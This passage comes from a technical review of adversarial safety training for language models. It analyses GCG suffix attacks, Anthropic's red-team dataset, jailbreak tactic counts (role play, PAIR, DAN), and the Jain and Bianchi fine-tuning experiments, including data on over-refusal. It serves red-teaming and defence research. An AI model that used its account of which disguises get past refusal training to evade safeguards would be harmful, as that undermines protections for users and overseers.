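Optimiser-generated attacks are a problem even in the best case, where the model learns a better concept of harm. GCG leaves the harmful request readable in the prompt, so a better concept may just give the search a different target. Fu and Wang's theory gives weak support for this concern. They prove an upper bound on a model's error under attack, and the bound falls as the embedding changes used in training get larger. It is therefore highest when training uses unaltered prompts, as mixing does. But a high upper bound does not show that the error is large,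 and the proof covers simplified transformers solving linear regression problems, with no harmful requests or refusals.

The two cases lead to different predictions about a model trained with red-team prompt mixing:

| Test | If refusal generalises to harm | If refusal covers only familiar forms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests on new topics | The model refuses most of them | It refuses those that resemble its training prompts |
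| Jailbreak prompts of a kind absent from training | ASR falls clearly | ASR barely changes until trainers add that kind |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | The model answers most of them | It refuses many of them |
| People who keep trying | They need far more attempts | They soon find a form that works |
| A new GCG search against the model | Little protection | Little protection |

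Better refusal of plain harmful requests would fit both cases unless the topics were far from those in the training prompts. Unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are more informative, particularly when the same model is tested on both, because a model that refuses nearly everything would pass the first test and fail the second. Refusal may also generalise in some ways but not others, such as across topics but not across languages, tenses or disguises.

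## What the human-written prompts contain

How far refusal has to generalise depends on what the training prompts cover. Jain and colleagues used Anthropic's collection of 38,961 attacks on chatbots, released in August 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered it.

### The task and the targets

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States talked to an AI assistant and tried to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The instructions suggested some topics, discouraged obvious profanity and asked for one topic per attack. Workers briefly described their plan in writing before they began. The researchers asked for four turns but set no strict limit, and most conversations lasted one to four.

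At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. A language model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so showing two gave the worker a second chance to catch a bad one. Anthropic also used these choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is. The researchers left the definition of "harmful" to the workers.

At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The ratings cluster at the two extremes, with more at 0, and workers reported success about 35% of the time. These ratings are only a rough guide. When three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations, their ratings and the original worker's had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised kappa to 0.49. Some workers may also have lacked the expertise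 to judge answers about weapons or chemistry.

Workers did not know which of twelve models they were attacking. There were four versions, each in three sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B):

| Version | 2.7B | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model with one example conversation in its prompt | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted with 14 examples of good behaviour | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
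| Rejection sampling: the preference model picks the 2 least harmful of 16 replies | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| Reinforcement learning to score well with the preference model | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The 52B prompted model received 46% of the attacks because Anthropic needed its conversations to train the preference model. The plain and prompted versions together received 70%, and at most a prompt, or training that imitated its effect, discouraged them from giving harmful answers. That probably shaped what people wrote, since a worker who gets a harmful answer to a direct question has no reason to disguise the question.

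### Who wrote the attacks, and about what

About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. The other 270 or so people averaged fewer than 30. Red-team prompt mixing averages the loss over the prompts it draws, so the habits of those 50 people dominate the harmful part of the training. If the trainer draws evenly from all the attacks, their prompts would account for about 25,000 of the 31,200 harmful samples in the earlier estimate for the 2023 experiment.

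Most workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more by working faster. Some reused a template asking for an insult, changing only the insult's target and first letter. These near-duplicates make the collection larger but add little to the range of attacks it covers.

Reviewers also tagged a sample of the conversations by topic. The five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Self-harm, terrorism and organised crime were less common. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models' training data included some Python. In their own informal attacks, the researchers found that asking the reinforcement-learning model to play a malevolent character worked, but the released data contain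 no such attacks. Role play was one of the disguises that later got past GPT-4 and Claude. According to its documentation, the dataset should not be treated as a complete collection of harms or attacks.

### Counting jailbreak tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a way to compare how much disguise different collections of prompts contain. The researchers read about 200 prompts from real chat logs and listed 35 jailbreak tactics, such as coded language or a fictional setting. They then had GPT-4 reduce each prompt to the plain request behind it and list every tactic used to disguise that request, defining any that were new. GPT-4 often described the same tactic in different words, so the researchers grouped definitions with similar meanings and counted each group as one tactic.

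Their comparison includes a training set that Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues built from 2,000 of Anthropic's red-team questions in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). It also includes PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it, and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a collection of human-written jailbreaks.

| Source of prompts | Prompts counted | Tactics per prompt | Distinct kinds |
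|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 500 | 1.77 | 66 |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 500 | 1.82 | 66 |
| PAIR | 400 | 4.64 | 162 |
| DAN | 666 | 6.57 | 510 |
| Real chat logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 |

The Anthropic row cites the red-team paper, but its label, HH-RLHF, is also the name of a companion dataset of human preferences. The ambiguity matters little because the set built from the red-team questions has almost the same counts.

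The chat logs contain 86 times as many kinds of tactic as the Anthropic sample, but they also contain 34 times as many prompts. The number of kinds rises with sample size even when the source stays the same. If a share qₖ of a source's prompts use tactic k, the expected number of kinds in n independently drawn prompts is

$$\mathbb{E}[K_n]=\sum_k \big(1-(1-q_k)^n\big)$$

A larger sample is more likely to include any given tactic. A tactic that appears in one prompt in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 500 prompts and an 81% chance in a sample of 16,854.

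We can still calculate a lower bound on the difference. Each of the 5,688 kinds occurs in at least one of the 16,854 chat-log prompts, and a random sample of 500 has about a 3% chance of including any given prompt. If the grouping stayed the same, 500 chat-log prompts should therefore contain at least 169 kinds on average, more than two and a half times the 66 in Anthropic's data. The true figure is probably well above 169, because the average kind occurs 18 or 19 times in the logs. The PAIR and DAN samples, which are close to 500 prompts, also contain far more kinds than Anthropic's data. The chat logs have 3.5 times as many tactics per prompt, a measure that does not depend on sample size in this way.

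How the researchers selected the chat-log prompts also affects the comparison. They started with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and kept only prompts that drew a harmful reply from Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training. The 6.26 figure therefore applies to prompts that worked on at least one model, not to what ordinary users type. Anthropic's collection includes many attempts that the people who wrote them rated as failures.

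A plain harmful request can score one or two, so the average of 1.77 does not mean that a typical red-team prompt contains nearly two disguises. The instructions described the prompt as a jailbreak and asked GPT-4 for every tactic, though they also warned it not to invent any. The original list of tactics includes asking politely and making an unusual harmful request, and one group formed from GPT-4's definitions includes directly telling the model to write something explicitly harmful. We would expect such a low average if most of the sample consisted of plain harmful requests.

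### Questions, commands and single prompts

Red-teamers were holding a conversation, so many of their attacks are questions, whereas test sets more often use commands. Jain and colleagues tested their defences on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the examples they show from it begin with verbs such as "outline", "write" and "provide".

Bianchi and colleagues tested whether the difference between questions and commands matters. They had GPT-3.5 turn red-team questions into commands, so that "What's the worst insult?" became "Compose a list of the worst insults." They then fine-tuned LLaMA on ordinary instructions plus safety examples written as questions, as commands, or as an even mixture. The model trained on questions complied with harmful commands more often than the one trained on commands, while the mixture did relatively well. They scored the responses with a model they had trained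 on the red-team workers' 0-to-4 ratings, so the scores may reflect some of the workers' inconsistency. The result still suggests that developers should include both forms.

If the trainer turns a conversation into a single training prompt by keeping only the opening message, the model gets no training on attacks that build up over several turns, and some opening messages may be harmless on their own. Questions from red-teamers are not always harmful either. Bianchi and colleagues sampled 100 questions from the harmful part of the companion dataset and found a few that were merely negative, including one asking why the television series *Breaking Bad* is bad. Pairing such questions with refusals would encourage over-refusal.

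### Why the recorded replies make poor refusals

Bianchi and colleagues advise against using the replies in the data as training targets, because they vary widely in safety and often contain no refusal. They also quote a warning from Anthropic that training chatbots on the data is likely to produce harmful models. Workers chose the more harmful reply at each turn, so the recorded conversations are presumably worse than the models' average behaviour.

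Replies from the safer models also have faults. Ganguli and colleagues report that the rejection-sampling models tended to avoid harm by being evasive. In one conversation, the reinforcement-learning model kept helping by giving made-up information before it refused.

The companion dataset has similar problems. In one exchange, a user asks for the best time to steal from a shop, and the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with stealing. MPT-7B-Chat, an open chatbot trained partly on that dataset, refused many harmful requests but often claimed not to understand others. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a 2024 audit of the dataset, also found quality problems and gaps in coverage.

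A trainer can avoid the faults in the recorded replies by supplying new refusals. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a reply to each question and reviewed the results by hand. But the ascent step that Jain and colleagues tried trains the model away from the recorded replies, which makes sense only if those replies are harmful. Workers reported getting a harmful reply only about a third of the time. Unless the trainer filters the replies first, this step will sometimes train the model away from an evasive answer or even a refusal.

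### What a model could learn from these prompts

A model trained on this collection with suitable refusals as targets could learn to refuse plain harmful questions, especially on the topics that workers chose most often. We expect it to improve less on harmful commands, unless the trainer rewrites some of the questions as commands. The prompts offer little practice in recognising requests hidden by role play, code or several layers of disguise, so any protection against those would have to come from generalisation.

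*WildTeaming at Scale* goes further, arguing that public safety data of this kind contain too few adversarial examples and that this limits how robust the resulting models can be. The counts support the first claim but can't establish the second, because they measure the prompts and not what a model learns from them. Training on 66 kinds of tactic may be enough if refusal generalises well, but otherwise even thousands may leave out the one an attacker uses next.

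The count also gives every kind of tactic the same weight, however common or effective it is. Some listed tactics are padding, such as an irrelevant instruction about style or length, and training on those could only teach a model to over-refuse elaborate prompts. But the 20 most common kinds account for only a small fraction of the tactics in the chat logs, so training on a few common kinds would miss most of the variety. Testing these possibilities requires training models on different prompts while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed, then attacking the resulting models. The WildTeaming researchers later did this with their own dataset.

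## The 2023 fine-tuning experiment

Jain and colleagues tested red-team prompt mixing on a model with 7 billion parameters. After training, the models still answered at least 89% of plain harmful requests, and at least 95% of the same requests with a GCG suffix attached. Before mixing, the model already answered nearly every plain request, so the suffix could barely raise the rate. These figures are therefore not clear evidence that mixing fails against GCG.

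### The three models

All three models derive from LLaMA-7B, Meta's first-generation model. For comparison, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on the Alpaca instructions alone for three epochs, which reproduces the chatbot Alpaca-7B. They fine-tuned a second copy for the same three epochs but drew 20% of its samples from Anthropic's red-team prompts (a mixing rate β of 0.2). For the third model, they trained Alpaca-7B for another 500 steps at the same mixing rate.

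Every harmful prompt had the same target, a refusal that begins "I am sorry, as an AI model". The paper does not explain how the researchers turned multi-turn conversations into single prompts, or whether they removed any harmless ones.

If the batch size was 128 throughout, the second model trained on about 31,200 harmful samples in roughly 1,200 steps, and the third on 12,800 in 500 steps.

The researchers measured ordinary usefulness with AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. A language model compares each reply with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. A model as good as text-davinci-003 would score about 50%.

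### The attack and the judge

The attack added a 20-token GCG suffix to harmful requests from AdvBench. Jain and colleagues optimised the suffix on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, another open chatbot derived from LLaMA. They describe no search against Alpaca or either model trained with mixing. The experiment therefore tested a transfer attack. A new search against the trained models would have been a harder test.

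They judged the replies with their list of 29 refusal phrases.

### Results

| Measure | Alpaca, no mixing | LLaMA with mixing | Alpaca with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing rate β | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Length of training | 3 epochs | 3 epochs | 500 further steps |
| ASR, plain request | 95% | 94% | 89% |
| ASR, with suffix | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| AlpacaEval score | 48.51% | 44.97% | 47.39% |

Mixing from the start lowered the attack success rate on plain requests by one point, and mixing after ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by six. With the suffix attached, both models' rates were within one point of the comparison model's.

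The AlpacaEval score fell by 3.5 points in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Other training choices can matter as much. When Jain and colleagues compared learning rates for ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored about 48% with the better one and about 44% with the other. Some of the 3.5-point drop may come from training on fewer ordinary instructions, if the harmful prompts replaced them.

The third model refused more often than the second although it probably saw fewer than half as many harmful prompts. Refusal may be easier to teach once a model follows instructions, or the harmful prompts may have had more effect because they came last. Some of the change may also have come from the extra training itself. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed a copy of Alpaca trained for 500 more steps without harmful prompts.

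### Why the suffix had almost nothing to add

GCG can raise the attack success rate (ASR) only on requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Alpaca refused 5% of requests without GCG, so even a perfect suffix could have raised its ASR by only five percentage points.

We can allow for this by calculating what share of a model's refusals the suffix removed:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{suffix}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}}}$$

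This is a net figure, because a suffix can also cause a refusal. Jain and colleagues also report both rates for Vicuna and Guanaco, which allows a comparison.

| Model | ASR, plain request | ASR, with suffix | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 78% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 94% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 20% |
| LLaMA with mixing | 94% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca with mixing | 89% | 95% | 55% |

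Vicuna and Guanaco refused often without the suffix, and the suffix removed most of those refusals. The percentages for the other three models are based on very few refusals. The 20% for Alpaca is one point out of five, and the 33% is two out of six.

If mixing had made the second model completely immune to the suffix, so that it treated a request with a suffix exactly like the plain request, its ASR under attack would have been 94% instead of 96%. For the third model, immunity would have meant 89% instead of 95%. Complete success and complete failure would therefore have produced almost the same ASR for the second model and similar ones for the third.

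The third model provides the only real hint of the suffix's effect. It refused 11% of plain requests but only 5% of requests with the suffix, so the suffix removed about half of its refusals. This fits the prediction that training on a fixed set of human-written prompts gives little protection against GCG, but the evidence is only a six-point difference in one model.

The same paper's paraphrasing defence, which rewrites each prompt before it reaches the model, reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 5% on Vicuna but only from 96% to 88% on Alpaca. The reduction was smaller on Alpaca because it would answer most of the harmful requests even without the adversarial suffix.

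### How uncertain the differences are

Jain and colleagues report one result for each training recipe, with no error bars or repeated runs. They don't say how many requests they tested to get these results. They used 100 AdvBench requests to test the perplexity filter, and the rates here are all whole percentages, which would be consistent with 100 requests here too.

The drop from 95% to 94% represents one request out of 100. Elsewhere the paper reports Vicuna's attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests as 5% in one table and 6% in another, so a one-point difference is not meaningful.

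The fall from 95% to 89% may be a real improvement, but the published rates aren't enough to tell. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 81% to 94% for the lower rate and from about 89% to 98% for the higher one. Comparing these intervals is too cautious if both models were given the same requests, because we should then count only the requests on which they differed. In the most favourable case, six requests changed from an answer to a refusal and none changed the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all six would go the same way about 3% of the time. If instead eight changed to a refusal and two changed to an answer, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

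Even this calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of requests. A second training run with the samples in a different random order might have produced a model that refused noticeably more or less often, and nobody can estimate the size of that effect from one run.

### What the phrase list measured

Phrase matching is a poor measure of whether a model gave harmful help. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for jailbreak attacks and defences, compared six judges on 300 prompts and replies, some harmful and some benign. Its phrase-matching judge, based on the method Jain and colleagues followed, matched the expert labels only 56.0% of the time. The experts agreed with one another on about 95% of the jailbreak examples.

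Alpaca is a small model from early 2023, so some of its "successful" answers were probably useless. The 95% figure therefore does not mean that it gave harmful help on 95 of 100 requests. The errors may also have affected the three models differently, since training can change how often a model rambles or adds a warning.

The list is better suited to the narrower question of whether the model learned the refusal it was trained to give. That refusal includes "I am sorry", which is on the list, so the judge would have detected it every time. An ASR of 94% therefore means that at most 6% of the second model's replies contained the trained refusal.

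### Why the models refused so little

This result needs explaining, because the model trained only on harmful prompts learned the refusal easily. About one in five of the second model's training samples had the refusal as the target, yet the model gave it in response to almost none of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

One possible reason is that the red-teamers' prompts were questions, while AdvBench's are commands. Many ordinary instructions are also commands, so a model could have kept its training loss low by learning to refuse hostile conversation and obey commands. That would fit what Bianchi and colleagues found when they trained on questions alone.

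Differences in topic may also have contributed. AdvBench includes requests for malicious scripts and for plans to break into computer networks, which have little in common with the insults and offensive opinions that red-teamers often tried to get from models.

The training may also not have worked as intended. If the researchers formatted the red-team prompts differently from the Alpaca instructions, for instance, the model could have learned to refuse only prompts in that format. The paper gives no sign of such an error, but the results don't rule it out.

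Jain and colleagues report ASR only for the AdvBench requests. A simple check of how often the trained models refused held-out red-team prompts would have helped to separate these explanations. A high refusal rate would mean that the models had learned to refuse but had not generalised to AdvBench, so the remedy would be more varied prompts. A low rate would suggest a problem with the training procedure.

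### Training away from the recorded replies

The second version of the method added an ascent step. For each red-team prompt x, with refusal r and recorded reply h, the trainer minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\;+\;\log p_\theta(h\mid x)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the recorded reply less likely.

With β at 0.2, the model repeated "cannot" or "harm" in response to most instructions. Jain and colleagues then reduced β to 0.1 and to 0.05, but the model still repeated a single token over and over for almost all prompts. They reported no robustness figures for this version because it was practically unusable.

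An attack success rate (ASR) would have been misleading in any case. The phrase list contains "I cannot" but not "cannot" alone or "harm", so a model that produced only the words "cannot" and "harm" would have scored as if every attack had succeeded.

A likely cause of the collapse is that the second term has no lower limit. The term is about −6.9 when the recorded reply has a probability of one in a thousand, −13.8 at one in a million, and −20.7 at one in a billion. Each thousandfold reduction lowers the loss by the same amount, even though a reply with a probability of one in a million is already very unlikely to appear.

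The gradients show how this affects training. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a single token with probability p, calculus gives the strength with which each kind of loss pushes on that token's score:

| Loss term | Direction | Strength of the push | Once the aim is achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log p, for a refusal token | Up | 1 − p | Fades to 0 as p approaches 1 |
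| log p, for a token of the recorded reply | Down | 1 − p | Grows to 1 as p approaches 0 |
| −log(1 − p), the bounded alternative | Down | p | Fades to 0 as p approaches 0 |

The push towards the refusal fades once the model has learned it, but the push away from the recorded reply continues throughout training and is strongest when the model has almost stopped giving that reply. Lowering β weakens this second push but doesn't stop it. Even at a β of 0.05, a batch of 128 samples contains about six red-team prompts.

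Repeatedly lowering the probability of one reply usually changes a model's other replies too, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them and the recorded replies consist largely of common words that good answers also need. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), which analyses attempts to make models forget information, points out that a model can lower a token's probability either by reducing that token's score or by raising the scores of others. Raising other scores might explain the repetition, since a token whose score rose everywhere could become the most likely choice at every position. This is a guess, because Jain and colleagues did not examine the scores inside their collapsed models.

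### Evidence for and against this explanation

The same problem appears in machine unlearning, where a developer tries to remove particular information from a trained model. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget the biographies of fictitious authors. The model's general usefulness soon fell to zero, and its output became gibberish.

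Adding a loss on the information the model was supposed to keep did not solve the problem. In the smallest task, forgetting 1% of the authors, the model forgot best after six training steps and then did much worse, with or without the extra loss. This resembles the 2023 result, in which the model collapsed even when up to 95% of its training samples were ordinary instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also analysed a much simpler model mathematically. They proved that under certain conditions ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point at a steady rate, so ten times as many steps take them about ten times as far. They proposed a replacement loss, which in one setting is

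$$2\log\!\left(1+\frac{p_\theta(h\mid x)}{p_0(h\mid x)}\right)$$

where p₀ is the probability under the original model. This loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient fades once the reply has become much less likely than it was at the start. In the simplified model the parameters then drift only logarithmically with the number of steps. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the loss would have the same gradient as ascent, apart from a constant factor.

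Later work on adversarial training, however, shows that gradient ascent can work when it is restrained. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models with the same log p term for harmful replies and kept them usable. They used cut-offs to stop training from pushing either loss term too far, included ordinary conversations, and trained only a small set of added parameters. They also tried −log(1 − p), which has a lower limit, but could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful, so bounding the loss does not guarantee a good result.

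Fu and Wang later varied the cut-offs in this method. In the original setting, the cut-off takes effect when the log-probability of the harmful reply falls to −5, a probability of about 0.7%. In a stricter setting, it takes effect at −3, or about 5%. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred each model's replies.

| Model | Before adversarial training | Cut-off at −3 | Cut-off at −5 |
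|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.86% | 36.66% | 23.60% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.96% | 15.76% | 12.12% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.70% | 67.51% | 67.65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.99% | 45.71% | 52.46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.14% | 77.07% | 71.11% |
| Gemma-2B | 63.96% | 41.75% | 38.91% |

All six models lost usefulness under both settings. Four lost more when the training could make the harmful reply even less likely, as the explanation would predict, but Llama-2 barely changed and Llama-3.1 lost less. Fu and Wang also changed the cut-off for the refusal term at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ascent.

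*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method with cut-offs needs ordinary data to keep the model from refusing safe prompts. The 2023 models had a different problem. They lost the ability to write proper sentences, which even a model that refuses everything can do, and ordinary data may not prevent that.

Two other features of the 2023 experiment could have contributed to the collapse. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the rate Zhang and colleagues used, and a rate that suits ordinary fine-tuning may be too high for ascent. The recorded replies were also poor targets, since many were probably harmless. Jain and colleagues did not test this version with a lower learning rate or filtered replies, so the lack of a lower limit is still the most likely cause but has not been proven.

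### The authors' conclusion and a narrower one

Jain and colleagues concluded that mixing red-team prompts into the fine-tuning data can slightly reduce the success of plain harmful requests, especially when training continues from an instruction-tuned model, but does not stop the same requests when an adversarial suffix is added. They found this unsurprising because they had not trained on prompts made by an optimiser, and suggested that adversarial training would need optimisers that were much faster but still strong. They presented the work as a baseline and called adversarial training for language models an open problem.

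In later work, Mazeika and colleagues cite the experiment for "negative results using simpler forms of adversarial training" and then report better results with R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues also cite it when they describe the first attempts at adversarial training for language models as ineffective.

That is a fair description of these particular models, which would have been unsafe to deploy with or without a suffix. The explanation about optimisers is harder to accept because it can't account for the plain requests. The models answered 94% and 89% of these, even though they contained no suffix, so a lack of practice against GCG was not the reason the models failed to refuse them.

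The experiment shows only that one recipe, applied to one small model with a single mixing rate and a single fixed refusal, taught the model very little about refusing AdvBench requests. It provides almost no evidence about how a suffix would affect a model that had learned to refuse them.

Vicuna would have been a better starting point. It refused 95% of plain requests, and the suffix reduced that to 21%. If researchers had fine-tuned Vicuna with red-team prompts and then repeated the GCG search against the fine-tuned model, they could have seen any protection as a refusal rate above 21%. They would also have needed a second copy with the same amount of extra training but no red-team prompts, to show that the prompts were responsible.

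## Experiments with plain harmful requests

Bianchi and colleagues reached almost the opposite result. Like Jain and colleagues, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca instructions mixed with prompts from Anthropic's red-team collection, but they found that a few hundred safety examples made the model's replies to plain harmful requests much less harmful.

### How the researchers trained and tested the models

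Bianchi and colleagues used the 2,000 red-team questions that GPT-3.5 had turned into commands, paired with GPT-3.5's replies, most of which were refusals with explanations. They trained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples, and trained a comparison model on the ordinary instructions alone.

The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. They trained for four epochs and kept the version that did best on held-out examples. They repeated the experiment with LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B and found similar patterns.

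The tests included 100 malicious commands, 178 commands to produce hateful claims, 40 commands on controversial subjects and 100 harmful questions. The researchers scored the replies with their harm model, trained on the red-team workers' 0-to-4 ratings, and with OpenAI's moderation service. The service gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of 11 categories, such as hate and violence, and the researchers used the highest. Two of the researchers also compared pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which model had written which.

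### How much harm fell

Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 hand-checked malicious commands. Jain and colleagues measured a rate of 95% for their copy of Alpaca, so both experiments started with a model that answered most harmful requests.

Harm scores fell with as few as 100 safety examples, and Bianchi and colleagues judged that 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial reduction. The model trained with 500 examples averaged 1.22 out of 4 on the malicious commands, compared with 1.65 for MPT-7B-Chat, an open chatbot trained partly on Anthropic's preference data.

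An average of 1.22 can't be converted into an attack success rate. A model could average 1.22 by giving very harmful replies to about three commands in ten and refusing the rest, or by giving slightly harmful replies to all of them.

Both judges had weaknesses. The harm model was trained only on red-team conversations, so it rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful. The researchers retrained it with 2,000 harmless examples, and the safety gains remained. The moderation service covers categories such as hate, self-harm and violence, so it might give a low score to advice that would help someone commit fraud. But the researchers' own comparisons also favoured the safety-tuned models on malicious commands, so the result doesn't depend on the automatic judges alone.

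Refusal also seems to have spread to new topics. In another test, models trained on more safety examples were less likely to comply when asked to justify dangerous everyday advice, such as lying on the ground when a hungry animal is chasing you. Such advice has little in common with the insults and crimes that red-teamers often asked about.

### General ability

The safety examples had no clear effect on general ability, as measured by BoolQ (reading), OpenBookQA (science knowledge), PIQA (physical common sense) and AlpacaEval, with ChatGPT as the judge for AlpacaEval.

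| Safety examples | Share of training data | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.22 | 34.6 | 79.71 | 31.83 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.25 | 34.6 | 79.76 | 33.50 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

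The AlpacaEval scores move up and down without a trend. To save money, the researchers used only 300 of its instructions, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.7 points. A test of that size could easily miss a drop like the 3.5 points Jain and colleagues saw. Still, one might expect a smaller loss here because the safety examples made up at most 9% of the data and did not replace any ordinary instructions.

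### Over-refusal and the amount of safety data

Training on safety examples made the models more likely to treat harmless prompts as unsafe. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about killing weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples wrongly treated more than half of them as unsafe, and models trained with more safety examples made this mistake more often. With only 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, but the effect was large enough for the human raters to notice. On these prompts, they often preferred the model with no safety training.

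Later studies found similar trends. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more safety examples improved safety less and less, while over-refusal on XSTest rose noticeably. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tried 100 to 2,000 safety examples on models that reason in writing before they answer and found that about 1,000 were enough.

These counts may not carry over to training sets of other sizes. Bianchi and colleagues kept the ordinary instructions at 20,000, so the number of safety examples and their share of the data rose together. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model, gives some evidence that the share matters. Over-refusal nearly doubled when its developers raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data, which fell from about 49% of the training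 data to 10.6%. Restoring the share of general data fixed most of the problem, although the developers measured this on only 34 harmless prompts.

### Questions, commands and opinions

The models' behaviour also depended on how requests were phrased. The researchers turned commands to argue for hateful or controversial claims into requests for an opinion by putting "Do you think that" in front of the claim. Every model gave safer replies to the opinion version, including the one with no safety examples. That model would disagree with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but would write an argument for the claim when told to. A developer who checks a model by asking for its views could therefore greatly overestimate its safety.

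In the earlier comparison of training formats, the models trained on questions did worse on harmful commands, but their harm scores were still low. Training on questions was therefore less effective for this test but still useful.

Bianchi and colleagues caution that their test prompts vary little in wording because they made many of them by adding a standard phrase to a claim. More varied wording might give different results.

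### Why the two 2023 experiments disagree

The designs differ in many ways at once:

| Feature | Jain and colleagues | Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | About 52,000 from Alpaca | 20,000 from cleaned Alpaca |
| Harmful prompts | Drawn from the red-team collection, with no rewriting described | Up to 2,000 questions rewritten as commands |
| Target reply | One fixed refusal | A separate reply for each prompt, checked by hand |
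| Share of harmful prompts | 20% | 0.5% to 9% |
| Harmful samples seen in training | About 31,200 or 12,800 | At most 400 to 8,000 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴, with LoRA |
| Judge | 29 refusal phrases | Harm model, moderation service and human comparison |
| Main test | AdvBench commands | Several sets, mostly commands |
| Result on plain requests | ASR fell by 1 or 6 points | Harm scores fell substantially |

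No study has started from the recipe of Jain and colleagues and changed these features one at a time, so any explanation of the disagreement is an inference. Too little safety training is an unlikely cause. The model that Jain and colleagues trained from the start received about 16 times as many harmful samples as the 500-example model received over four epochs, yet it still answered 94% of plain harmful requests.

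*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides evidence against the quality of the refusals as a better explanation, even though one team used a single stock reply and the other wrote a reply for each prompt. Kim and Kim fine-tuned newer base models on 1,024 Alpaca instructions and 256 of the safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues, which happens to give the same 20% share that Jain and colleagues used. They then varied only the text of the refusals.

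| Target reply | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench requests answered | Mistral-7B, AdvBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Short refusal only | 3% | 5% |
| Short refusal and explanation | 2% | 1% |

Short refusals worked nearly as well as full ones on the test set that Jain and colleagues used. So neither a bare refusal nor a 20% share necessarily prevents a model from learning to refuse these requests. The evidence is limited, though, because the short refusals varied in wording, unlike the fixed one from 2023, and the comparison included no model trained without safety examples. The newer base models may also have learned something about refusing from web text that quotes chatbots.

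The 20% share came with heavy over-refusal. Kim and Kim found that when the targets included both a refusal and an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B fully answered only 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts and Mistral-7B only 49%. That is roughly as bad as the earlier result with 2,000 examples, although these models trained on only 256. The two results are not directly comparable, because Kim and Kim used a stricter judge that also counted partial refusals, but they fit the idea that the share matters as well as the number of examples.

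Differences between the prompts are a more likely cause of the disagreement. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that the safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues closely resemble AdvBench, because most are single commands asking for help with something harmful. The original red-team conversations are much less like AdvBench in form and topic. The difference between questions and commands probably explains only part of the gap, because training on questions also reduced harm.

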